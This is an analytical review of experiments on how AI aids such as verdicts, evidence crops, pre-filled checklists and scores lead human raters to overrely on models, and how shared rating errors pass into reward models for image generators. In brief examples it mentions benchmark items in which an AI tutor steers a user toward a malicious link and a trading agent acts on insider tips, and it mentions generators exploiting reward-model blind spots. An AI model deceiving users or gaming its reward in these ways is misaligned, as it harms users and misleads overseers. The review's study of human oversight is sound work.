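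Which display is best depends on how often the assistant is right. If the percentages in the table held for other sets of sentences, showing raters only the evidence would give the highest accuracy until the assistant was right about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, accepting the assistant's judgement without any rater would be more accurate than either display. The full output would be best only between those two figures. The percentages would probably change on easier sentences, but the calculation suggests that giving raters a verdict and its reasons may be the best choice only within a narrow range of assistant accuracy.

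The assistant can reach a wrong judgement from good evidence. If it found the right quote but misread it, a rater who sees only the quote can still reach the right answer. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of overreliance does not account for this. The 64.0% for evidence therefore does not show that raters could resist misleading quotes, because some of the quotes behind wrong judgements may have been good. Part of the gain may also come from raters being more willing to commit to an answer, since the study counted "Can't confidently assess" as wrong.

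### Evidence and explanations in other fact-checking experiments

An earlier experiment found much the same trade-off. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people each judge 20 claims written to be hard to check. Sixteen people saw each of five displays. ChatGPT's explanations included a verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims.

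| Shown to participants | Correct when the explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, explanation and verdict | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

People were about as accurate with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), but they took two and a half minutes per claim with passages and one minute with explanations. The explanations also caused an overreliance of 14 points. Showing the passages alongside the explanations added nearly two minutes per claim and did not significantly reduce the errors. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people who had only the passages did better (54%) than people who also had its explanation (43%), although the margin of error is wide because each group had only 16 people.

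Opposed arguments reduced overreliance in both experiments, but they also helped raters less where the assistant was right. At DeepMind, raters shown two opposed outputs did no better in those cases than unaided raters. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, on claims that the ordinary explanation got right, people shown opposed explanations scored 12 points higher than those shown only the claim, but 14 points lower than those shown the ordinary explanation. Different baselines may account for some of the difference between the studies, since DeepMind's unaided raters could search the web, while Si's saw only the claim. The opposed outputs at DeepMind were also twice as long as the next longest display, and Jain and colleagues had not trained the assistant to argue both sides. They suggest that raters may have ignored the opposed outputs.

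Explanations can also discourage people from looking at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and certainty score. Participants could click to open two evidence documents on the same screen, and some also saw one of two kinds of written explanation. They chose whether to use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% of those who saw the two kinds of explanation.

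Despite this, explanations did not significantly increase how often people accepted wrong verdicts. They accepted 35.5% without an explanation, and 32.1% or 39.5% with one, depending on its type. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. People unsure of a verdict could also easily choose "do more research", an option that a rater who has to give a score doesn't have. But judging by the clicks, a rater given a fluent explanation may stop checking sooner, even if her answers do not immediately get worse.

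Placing the evidence on the same screen probably encouraged people to use it. Nearly everyone in Warren and colleagues' study opened at least one document, whereas people in an earlier experiment they cite for comparison opened any of the linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. An image aid that requires the rater to open a separate viewer and find the suspect area may therefore get much less use than one that shows an enlargement beside the image.

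### Motivation and practice

Paying for accuracy did not stop raters from overrelying on the assistant. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they judged at least six sentences and got at least 80% right. On the sentences where the assistant was wrong, the bonus raised unaided accuracy from about 61% to 67%. Raters who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and judgement were still right on only about 40% of those sentences, based on the regression coefficient. The bonus seems to have improved people's own checking without making them better at rejecting wrong judgements. Raters also spent more time per sentence with every display, so rushing does not explain the overreliance.

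Later, Jain and colleagues repeated three of the displays with raters from the whole pool, many of whom had done this task or similar ones before. Unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences was 74.1%, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full output with confidence significantly lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004), while the full output without confidence had no significant effect.

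Unaided raters in the second wave, who had more practice, did almost 7 points better than those in the first, but raters shown the full output and confidence did only about a point better than their less practised counterparts. An aid that supplies the answer may prevent raters from using skills they have acquired. However, the two waves were not a controlled test of practice. The mix of people changed, some may have left because they disliked the task, and raters in the second wave could take part in more than one condition. It is safer to conclude that an aid that helps one group of raters may not help a better group.

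Practice with an aid does not necessarily produce that better group. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed news items with an AI. Over four weeks, their passive agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, and they became worse at detecting fake content on their own. The DeepMind raters had gained at least some of their experience without the assistant, which may be why they improved. A team that gives new raters an aid from their first day may never learn how good they could have become without it.

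### Crops, counts and explained answers for images

None of these experiments asked people to rate generated images, so applying them to image rating requires inference. The closest equivalent to showing evidence alone would be an enlarged crop of a hand, or boxes around each cup in the picture, with no statement about whether anything is wrong. The equivalent of the full output would be a VLM's answer, "No, the image does not match the prompt", with an explanation that there are three cups instead of four and a score of 0.35. The DeepMind results suggest that the full output would help raters more when the VLM was right and harm them more when it was wrong. In the face experiment by Boyd and colleagues, people likewise accepted more wrong verdicts when a heatmap accompanied them.

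An image aid can reveal its verdict even after the explicit verdict is removed. If the prompt asks for four cups and the aid shows the number 3 beside the image, raters can see that it found an error. Boxes without a number leave the counting to the rater. Similarly, if the aid enlarges only the hands it flags as faulty, raters will soon learn that an enlarged hand is supposed to be faulty. Enlarging every hand, face and piece of lettering would avoid this hint but give raters more to inspect.

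Two experiments with ordinary images offer some support for aids that give people something to compare or check. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) compared ways of helping people decide whether an image classifier was right. On a standard set of photographs, people did better with three similar training images than with heatmaps or confidence scores. A rater unsure whether a trumpet has the right number of valves might gain more from photographs of real trumpets than from a red patch over the valves.

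He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, tested scores that rate the quality of a VLM's explanation. Participants read a VLM's answer and explanation without seeing the image, and decided whether the answer was correct. In one case the VLM wrongly answered "noon" and mentioned a clock, but not the time on it. To get one quality score, the researchers multiplied the share of the explanation's visual details that another VLM could confirm by a measure of how well the explanation ruled out other answers. Showing participants this score raised their accuracy by 11.1 points and reduced belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points.

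The gain suggests that a score can reduce overreliance if it distinguishes good answers from bad ones, which the confidence scores at DeepMind could hardly do because their range was so narrow. But the participants in this study had no other way to check the explanation. An image rater can look for the clock herself, so a quality score would be less useful to her, and it could mislead her where both VLMs make the same mistake.

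The comparison with fact-checking is weakest when the rater is looking for artifacts. A quote from a website gives the rater new evidence about a factual claim, but the evidence for a sixth finger is already in the image, and a crop adds only magnification and a hint about where to look. A crop should therefore help little with conspicuous faults and more with fine ones. Raters can also check a wrong flag faster, since counting fingers takes a second or two and verifying a claim may take minutes. Wrong verdicts about simple, visible properties may therefore do less harm than they did at DeepMind.

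The rater loses that protection when she doesn't know enough to judge what she sees, such as the angle of a shadow or the markings of an unfamiliar animal. A diagram of the light source or a reference photograph would then serve the same purpose as the quote, and a confident explanation from the VLM could mislead her just as easily.

The machine also chooses which part of the image to crop. The DeepMind raters had one sentence to judge, and the assistant searched for evidence on every claim it found there. An image has far more places where something can go wrong, and a rater shown a crop of one may search the others less. Evidence-only aids could therefore make raters less likely to accept false flags without helping them find unflagged errors.

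## Pre-filled answers and the machine errors that raters stop correcting

A rater can be given a VLM checklist that is already filled in, so that she only approves or changes each answer. She then contributes mainly by correcting the wrong answers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how many of a model's errors people correct with and without an aid built on that model. Their tasks involved only text, but one of their aids closely resembles a pre-filled checklist.

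### Suggested answers and pre-filled sub-questions

Shi and colleagues had 416 people judge 3,957 items from eight collections, all chosen because both people and models make many mistakes on them. Participants decided, for example, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Three people judged each item without an aid, three with one aid and three with another, for a total of 35,613 judgements. The most common answer among the three counted as the group's answer.

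The first evaluation aid showed raters up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. It listed the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence so that raters would be less inclined to defer to the model's top answer.

With the second aid, Gemini 3 Flash divided the item into sub-questions and answered each one several times. If its answers to a sub-question mostly agreed, the interface filled in that answer as a suggestion the rater could edit. The rater answered the remaining sub-questions herself. The model then divided the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for her to review. A VLM checklist for an image would work similarly, with the prompt's elements as the sub-questions.

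### Fewer corrections at nearly the same accuracy

The table compares each aid with unaided groups on the same items. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| | All items | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, split by Sonnet's answers | 62.5% | about 76% | 36.7% |
| Suggested answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | about 84% | 20.6% |
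| Unaided, split by Gemini's answers | 62.5% | about 78% | 36.2% |
| Pre-filled sub-questions from Gemini | 64.5% | about 89% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the aided groups corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the items and wrong on about 1,370. Unaided groups got about 500 of those right, while groups shown its suggested answers got only about 280. Overreliance, the drop in accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong, was 16 points with the suggested answers and 14 with the sub-questions.

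A second model can't easily replace those lost corrections. Gemini was slightly more accurate overall than the unaided groups, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did in seven of the eight collections. People were useful because their mistakes differed from Sonnet's, and the aids reduced that difference.

The effects varied widely between tasks. Both aids raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when laws or medical guidance treat groups of people differently. The suggested answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions that called for a web search, because the model behind the aid could not search the web. On detailed household plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the suggested answers and to 84.9% with the sub-questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

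Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational because they collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of random assignment. The aided and unaided groups may therefore have differed in ability. But ability is unlikely to explain why the aided groups did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, since a weaker group should do worse on every kind of item. The budget allowed only one model per aid, so the study cannot show whether the small differences between the aids come from their design or from the models used, Sonnet and Gemini. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the answer the model gave when working alone, which was not always the answer the aid displayed. The two answers probably differed most on the factual questions, where the model working alone could search the web.

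Pre-filled answers may prevent more corrections when people rate images. Unaided groups corrected little more than a third of the models' errors on these difficult texts, whereas people are nearly perfect at answering questions about conspicuous image artifacts that many VLMs miss. But raters can also more easily reject a wrong suggestion about a conspicuous artifact, so the text results probably apply better to subtle ones.

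### Correct alternatives that raters passed over

Raters who were shown alternatives still usually chose the model's top answer when it was wrong. When the correct answer was also on the list, they picked it only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% on the pairs of chatbot replies. Both tasks had two possible answers, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The items were hard, and many people would have been wrong without the list. But raters could not see how the model ranked the answers, so they were not simply following a ranking. A likelier cause is that the rationales for the model's top answer were more persuasive.

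In one item, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and then mentioned the tips in a report to its manager. Raters had to judge whether the report was deceptive. The correct answer was "no", and all three unaided raters gave it. The aid listed both answers, with a rationale for "yes" that described the report as an attempt to obscure the reason for the trade. All three aided raters followed this suggestion and answered "yes", evidently despite doubts, since they were less confident than the unaided raters.

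On the questions about cultures, the second aid filled in 96% of the sub-questions and left none for the rater to answer in 86.5% of the sessions. Changing a filled-in answer also takes more work than accepting it, which discouraged the crowd workers that Beck and colleagues studied from objecting.

Several pre-filled answers can look like separate reasons for a conclusion when they all reflect one preference of the model. For one pair of chatbot replies, the aid filled in "Option B" for the sub-questions on which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall. All three raters who saw the aid chose B, while all three unaided raters had correctly chosen A. A row of ticks beside an image could mislead raters in the same way if a VLM misread the scene once and answered several questions from that misreading.

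A developer might try to recover the lost corrections with a rule that keeps the model's answer unless the rater is more confident. Shi and colleagues tested such a rule with individual raters. On items that Sonnet got wrong, combining its answers with those of raters who had seen its suggestions was 7.2 points less accurate than combining them with those of unaided raters. For Gemini's sub-questions the loss was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. The trading item shows why the rule fails. Sonnet's confidence was low enough to pass the decision to the raters, but the aided raters had already adopted its answer.

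### Two suggestions on the hardest questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a similar aid on questions for which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The questions covered specialist knowledge, puzzles, long texts and deception. Raters saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations. On the 122 questions in the main analysis, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without the aid to 38.3% with it, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. Rishub Jain, first author of the fact-checking study, led both this project and the later one by Shi and colleagues.

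About two thirds of the gain came from the 46 questions that the model got right, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not a significant change. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance because the aid helped much more when the model was right, and because people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time even when its main answer was wrong. Under the stricter definition, which requires accuracy to fall, individual raters did not overrely. Their accuracy was already low on the questions the model got wrong, and its second suggestion was sometimes correct when the first was wrong.

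However, raters often overlooked a correct second suggestion, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the raters anchored on the first. Order cannot fully explain this, since raters in the study by Shi and colleagues also passed over correct answers shown in random order.

Xu and colleagues also tried dividing questions into sub-questions and having the model combine the answers. This failed on all 17 deception questions. In one conversation, an AI tutor was steering a user towards a malicious link, but the model produced ten sub-questions about gardening, the topic of the lesson, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A checklist for the prompt about bicycles and plastic cows could likewise leave out an item for a cow with five legs.

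### What a majority vote does to shared errors

Image-rating teams usually collect several ratings per image and combine them. This works well when raters make unrelated mistakes, because two raters are then unlikely to make the same mistake on the same image. For example, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that a majority vote of three human coders agreed with language models more closely than individual coders did, by 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, partly because the vote removed individual variation.

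If each of three raters independently finds an error with probability p, the probability that at least two find it is

P(majority) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The table applies this to an unflagged error that unaided raters find 70% of the time and aided raters 40%, as in the invented example at the beginning. It also gives the results of two other rules for combining marks.

| Rule for recording the error | Unaided raters (p = 0.7) | Aided raters (p = 0.4) |
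|---|---|---|
| At least one of three marks it | 97.3% | 78.4% |
| At least two mark it | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| All three mark it | 34.3% | 6.4% |

When each rater's detection rate falls by 30 points, the majority's falls by 43. Majority voting improves detection if each rater is more likely than not to find the error, but worsens it if each is more likely to miss it, so hiring more raters doesn't help. With five raters, the majority finds the error 83.7% of the time without the aid and 31.7% with it. Leaving two of three raters unaided would help more, raising the majority's detection rate to 65.8%. Counting an error whenever any rater marks it misses the fewest errors, but it also records every rater's false alarms.

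The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that raters miss errors independently. If aided raters always found the same 40% of unflagged errors, a majority vote would also find 40%, so the second and third ratings would neither help nor hurt.

The results of Xu and colleagues show pooling losing most of its value. Figures marked "about" are again calculated from the published totals.

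| | One unaided rater | Majority of three, unaided | One aided rater | Majority of three, aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Model right (46) | 43.5% | about 52% | 60.9% | about 65% |
| Model wrong (76) | 19.3% | about 25% | 24.6% | about 22% |

Pooling raters' answers by majority vote raised unaided accuracy by 6.8 points and aided accuracy by 0.2. On the questions that the model got wrong, individual raters did slightly better with the aid, but aided majorities got 17 answers right and unaided majorities got 19, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Plausibly, though, the aid makes pooling less effective because unaided raters who get a question wrong may give different wrong answers, which don't outvote a single correct one, while suggestions lead raters to the same wrong answer. On the 20 questions that required a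 web search, pooling raised unaided accuracy from 31.7% to 45% and lowered aided accuracy from 36.7% to 30%, the same as the model's score.

Pooled labels also move towards suggestions when there is no correct answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) studied subjective labelling of quotations, using the labels that at least three of five annotators chose. The overlap between these labels and GPT-4's was about 40% when annotators worked alone, and rose by 40% or more when they reviewed GPT-4's suggestions. *JABER* (2026), which proposes a quality-control method for annotation, warns that conventional checks can count agreement caused by a shared bias as strong evidence that a label is correct.

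Giving each rater a different model's answers would only partly reduce the similarity between raters' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share many errors, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In the 2026 benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

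Pooling answers can also distort a comparison between aided and unaided raters. An early version of Shi and colleagues' data had about seven unaided answers per factual question but about three aided ones. The unaided panel was more accurate simply because more people voted, which reversed the apparent effect of the aids until the researchers removed the extra answers.

### From shared errors to a reward model

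A reward model trained on comparisons gives each image a score r, and usually predicts the raters' choice with

P(raters prefer image 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose two images are alike except that one has an artifact. A rater who notices it prefers the clean image, and a rater who doesn't notice picks at random. If 70% notice, 85% prefer the clean image, and a reward model trained on their ratings learns a penalty of ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, for the artifact. Now suppose raters use an aid, and notice 97% of the artifacts it flags and 40% of those it misses. The learned penalties are 4.18 for the kind of artifact the aid flags and 0.85 for the kind it misses. A reward model trained on unaided ratings would have penalised both kinds equally, but a generator tuned on the aided ratings gains about five times as much reward from avoiding the flagged kind.

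This example is invented, and the link from an aid's omissions to a worse image generator is an inference. Shi and colleagues suggest that if aids lead people to reproduce a language model's errors, feedback that people have reviewed may still reward wrong or unsafe behaviour, but they did not train a model on their ratings.

Research on text models supports parts of the route from label errors to the trained system. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that models improved more when 20% to 25% of the human preferences in their two training datasets were reversed because a model had judged them wrong. Errors in human labels can therefore affect the trained system. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes how a reward model memorises erroneous patterns and the system tuned on it then exploits the resulting blind spots.

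It is less clear whether shared errors do more damage than random ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that they do, because training can tolerate a good deal of random error, but a model learns a bias that pushes many ratings in one direction, and more data of the same kind may not remove it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. In its experiments, a systematic shift in the ratings barely affected reward models, whereas random labels lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random to 72.2% when three quarters were. But shifting ratings in the same direction can leave most answers in the same order, while an aid that hides only certain faults changes which image wins. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that errors from such an aid would do little harm.

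The developer may not notice the result. If she evaluates the tuned generator with the same VLM, or with raters who see its answers, the evaluation is likely to miss the same faults that the training ratings missed.

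## Whether scores and checklists move attention from aesthetics to prompt fidelity

An aid can change ratings even when everything it displays is correct. Many aids for image raters report on prompt fidelity, because a VLM can count objects more easily than it can judge beauty. A rater who sees a fidelity score or checklist beside every image may start to prefer the image that follows the prompt over the one that looks better. Neither choice is a mistake, so comparing raters' accuracy when the aid is right with their accuracy when it is wrong would not reveal the change.

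### Three ways an aid can change a preference

Suppose that a rater's overall score for an image is a weighted average of two judgements,

overall = w · fidelity + (1 − w) · aesthetics

where w is the weight she gives to fidelity. Image A follows its prompt closely but looks dull, with a fidelity of 0.9 and an aesthetic rating of 0.4. Image B is handsome but less accurate, with 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights, B wins by 0.70 to 0.65. A's lead over B is 0.7w − 0.4, so A wins once w is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

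Now a fidelity score appears beside each image, and the rater picks A. She may have begun to care more about fidelity. She may have gone back to B because of its low score and noticed that a cup was missing. Or she may have factored the displayed score into her overall rating without looking at either image again.

| What changed | Image A | Image B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no aid, equal weights) | 0.65 | 0.70 | B |
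| Fidelity weight rises to 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.68 | A |
| Rater finds a new error in B, whose fidelity falls to 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.60 | A |
| Displayed score makes up 20% of the overall rating | 0.70 | 0.68 | A |

If the displayed score matches the rater's own view of fidelity, letting it make up a share c of her overall rating has the same effect as raising her fidelity weight from w to w + c(1 − w). With w at 0.5 and c at 0.2, the new weight is 0.6. As long as the scores are accurate, researchers therefore cannot tell from overall ratings alone whether a rater cares more about fidelity or is partly copying the score.

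Showing raters a wrong score helps distinguish those who give fidelity more weight from those who copy the score or use the aid only to look for errors. Suppose the aid gives image B a fidelity of 0.95 when it is really 0.6. A rater who weights fidelity at 0.6 but judges B's fidelity herself still rates B at 0.68 and prefers A. A rater who copies the score now gives B 0.75 and prefers it. A rater who uses the aid only to look for errors finds nothing new in B and leaves it at 0.70. Asking for a separate fidelity rating also helps, because a rater who has found a missing cup will lower that rating, while one who has only given fidelity more weight will not.

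The aid is meant to help raters notice errors such as the missing cup. Copying its score is anchoring, which does harm wherever the score is wrong. Giving more weight to prompt fidelity and less to aesthetics is harder to classify, since the rater hasn't made an error, but it means aided ratings can't be compared with earlier unaided ones. A generator that produces accurate but dull pictures would rise in the ranking even though no generator's pictures had changed.

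### What raters weigh without an aid

An aid can increase the weight raters give to prompt fidelity most when that weight is low to begin with. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images from 14 open generators. The researchers used a five-point scale to compare each pair on aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, object adherence and style, and then overall, and they saw no machine judgements. College students also rated a subset, and their ratings correlated with the researchers' at 0.75 to 0.88.

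Overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that object adherence may matter relatively little to people's preferences. Raters may still have considered prompt fidelity, because composition, which correlated strongly with the overall rating, covered whether objects were where the prompt had put them.

Raters can also give a factor substantial weight even if it correlates weakly with their overall rating. In an invented example, raters weight fidelity and aesthetics equally, but the images in a pair differ three times as much in aesthetics as in fidelity. If the two differences are unrelated, the overall rating correlates at 0.95 with aesthetics and only 0.32 with fidelity. Object adherence may have correlated weakly because both images usually contained the right objects. The strong correlations may also be inflated,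 since one person filled in all seven ratings for a pair, and a general liking for one image could have raised all its ratings.

VLMs showed a different pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings correlated highly with its ratings of both object adherence and aesthetics. A rater who copies such a model's overall verdict would therefore adopt its weighting of these criteria along with its mistakes, even if the aid never displayed a fidelity score. The study examined only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in this way. Both date from 2024, and newer models may weight the criteria differently.

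The VLMs' ratings also matched human ratings most closely on object adherence. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ones at 0.50 for objects, compared with 0.38 for aesthetics and 0.35 for artifacts. A developer who displays the machine ratings that best match human ones will therefore display fidelity, which had the weakest link to people's overall ratings. VQAScore, the single fidelity score introduced earlier, correlated with overall ratings at 0.36, while PickScore, a model trained on human preferences, reached 0.50. Copying a fidelity score into an overall rating would change many preferences.

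Priorities also depend on what the image is for. In *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2024), nine annotators rated generated images for 1,338 prompts on a scale of 1 to 4. For each prompt, three annotators judged suitability as a phone background, three as a slide illustration, and three as a T-shirt graphic.

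| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Within phone background | 0.35 |
| Within presentation | 0.44 |
| Within T-shirt | 0.45 |
| Presentation and T-shirt | 0.46 |
| Presentation and phone background | 0.30 |
| T-shirt and phone background | 0.29 |

The first three figures measure agreement within each purpose by comparing one annotator with the average of the other two. The last three measure agreement between purposes by comparing averages of three annotators. An average of three people is steadier than one person's rating, so if purpose made no difference, agreement between purposes should have been higher than agreement within them. For presentations and T-shirts, the two were about the same, which suggests at most a small effect. Judgements of phone backgrounds differed more clearly from those for the other two purposes. There were only nine annotators, and different people judged each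 purpose, so individual taste could account for some of these differences.

In their written comments, the annotators said they based their ratings on how the image looked, how well it matched the text, and how it depicted the requested object. If the rating form states no purpose, each rater has to decide how much weight to give each of these. Showing a fidelity score beside the image could lead raters to give more weight to the match with the text, if they take the score as a hint about what their employer wants.

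### How the rating form changes the answer

The wording and layout of a form can change ratings even when raters see no machine opinion. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected about 108,000 judgements of images from four generators, using 2,000 prompts and four kinds of form, all about prompt fidelity. Raters scored the match with the prompt on a scale, marked individual words of the prompt, answered yes/no questions about its elements, or compared two images side by side. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1 for the half of the prompts that came from existing collections. The side-by-side form has no column because it doesn't score images individually.

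| Generator | Words marked | Rating scale | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Muse | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Imagen | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes second on two of the forms and last on the yes/no questions, while Imagen does the reverse. Some of the differences are unreliable, because raters agreed poorly when they used the scale on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36). Wiles and colleagues also tested the differences for statistical significance and found no clear winner between SDXL and Muse on these prompts. The forms contradicted each other less often on prompts where raters agreed well, so the choice of form probably matters most where fidelity is hard to judge.

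A VLM checklist is a set of questions about the prompt's elements, and it might change the ratings even with the answers left blank. If a team replaces a rating scale with a pre-filled checklist, any shift in its ratings could come from the new form or from the machine answers.

The number of checklist items matters too. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a checklist that a language model writes for each prompt.

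The checklist has ten yes/no criteria, and an image's reward is the share it meets. Feng and colleagues use this reward to train generators, not to guide raters, but the same arithmetic applies to a rater who forms her overall impression by counting ticks. If nine criteria concern the prompt and one concerns looks, fidelity has a weight of 0.9, and image A beats image B by 0.85 to 0.62. In general, N fidelity items and one aesthetic item give fidelity a weight of N/(N + 1), so A wins with as few as two fidelity items. Because longer prompts add fidelity items, the rater would give looks less weight as prompts get longer, without deciding to.

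Forms for marking artifacts raise a similar problem. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026), six annotators with postgraduate training in computer vision or machine learning judged images from three generators, using 30 prompts that often produce artifacts. They first scored each image from 1 to 5. They also painted over the artifacts with a brush, and the share of painted pixels served as the brush score. Agreement rose from 0.39 with the scale to 0.82 with the brush. The share of images on which two annotators differed by at least 40% of the scoring range fell from 62.2% to 0%.

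The fall in extreme disagreements to zero is weaker evidence than the rise in agreement. On a 5-point scale, a difference of two points counts as extreme. If the brush's range runs from no pixels to all of them, two annotators' painted areas would have to differ by 40% of the image, which could hardly happen when the flaw is a malformed hand. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement, takes account of how much the scores vary. But it compares only the amount painted, so two annotators who painted equally large patches in different places would count as agreeing.

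Marking faults with a brush also changes how much each one counts. Eldesokey and colleagues object that a single score can penalise minor defects too heavily. Painted area can give serious defects too little weight, since a sixth finger may cover less than 1% of the image and still ruin it, while a slightly smeared sky covers a third. An artifact heatmap might have the same effect on raters if they judge an image by how much of it is red.

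### Choices in which one attribute is a number

Numbers can change people's choices even when they add no information. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people. Participants typically chose between two options, each better on one of two attributes. One attribute, selected at random, appeared as a number, and the other appeared as words, a letter grade, icons or a bar.

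The table shows how often people chose the option that was better on the attribute named in the first column. Cohen's h measures the distance between two percentages, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Choice (attribute) | That attribute as a number | Other attribute as a number | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel (guest rating) | 51.6% | 33.0% | 0.38 |
| Intern (management grade) | 83.8% | 68.9% | 0.36 |
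| Conference site (connectedness) | 78.0% | 60.8% | 0.38 |
| Worker to hire, with real pay (maths score) | 66.5% | 54.5% | 0.25 |
| Charity, national sample (financial accountability) | 56.0% | 25.9% | 0.62 |

Chang and colleagues call this pattern quantification fixation. Unfamiliar words do not explain it, because participants in the conference experiment had a key that translated every verbal grade into its number. In the hiring experiment, the maths score better predicted how much the chosen worker would earn for the participant. Participants who saw the other score as a number earned 6% less.

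These differences overstate what a fidelity score would do, since they compare a number on one attribute with a number on the other, whereas an aid adds a number where there was none. One experiment, on which of two engineers to promote, also had a condition with no numbers. When both attributes were described in words, 32.7% chose the engineer more likely to advance. This rose to 44.2% when only the likelihood of advancement was given as a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the likelihood of staying with the firm was. Each change is about 11 points, with an h of about 0.24, a little under two thirds the size of the effects for hotels and conference sites.

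Each change is about 0.5 in log odds, the scale on which a reward model represents preferences. If a fidelity score had the same size of effect on images, it would turn an even split between images A and B into about 62% for A. The reward model would then learn a bonus of about 0.5 for A, a little under a third of the 1.73 penalty calculated earlier for an artifact that 70% of raters notice. A bias of that size would matter most when comparing generators of similar quality.

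Chang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to how easily people can compare numbers. In an experiment on public works, scores such as 75/100 and 25/100 moved choices by 9 points towards the project that was better on the numerical attribute. When the same values appeared as 51/68 and 23/92, choices moved by about 6 points the other way. The effect was also larger among people who felt more comfortable with numbers. In the national sample, it was about 40 points for people one point above average on a measure of that comfort and about 20 points for those one point below. Measured skill with numbers made no reliable difference.

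People's stated priorities did not change. In an experiment on restaurants, 72.4% said that cost mattered more than travel time when cost was given as a number, and 76.4% said so when travel time was given as a number. Participants therefore do not seem to have taken the number as a hint about what was important, which counts against the idea that a fidelity score influences raters because they see it as a sign of what their employer wants. Asking raters about their priorities would also probably not reveal a shift toward prompt fidelity.

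The comparison with images has a serious weakness. Participants learned about both attributes of a hotel only from the screen. An image rater sees for herself whether a picture is attractive, and a strong visual impression may be harder to displace than a bar or a row of stars. A fidelity score also adds information, while the numbers in these experiments replaced descriptions of the same facts. Part of any change in image ratings would therefore come from errors that the score helped raters find.

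### Whether a rater knows what the number means

A number has less influence on people who can't tell whether it is good. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay for options, showing some students two together and others only one. In each study, one option was better on an attribute that was easy to judge without a comparison, and the other was better on an attribute that was hard to judge that way.

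| Options | Easy to judge alone | Hard to judge alone | Students | Strength of the reversal (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music dictionaries | Torn cover or none | Number of entries | 116 | 4.56 |
| Programmers | Average grade | Programs written | 112 | 4.94 |
| Televisions | Warranty in months | Clarity score | 98 | 3.47 |
| CD changers | Number of discs | Sound distortion | 202 | 3.32 |

People who saw both options offered more for the one that was better on the hard-to-evaluate attribute, while those who saw only one offered more if it was the one that was better on the easy-to-evaluate attribute. Assuming the study's three groups were equal in size, students who saw only one programmer offered about 1.3 standard deviations more if that candidate was the one with better grades, which is a large effect.

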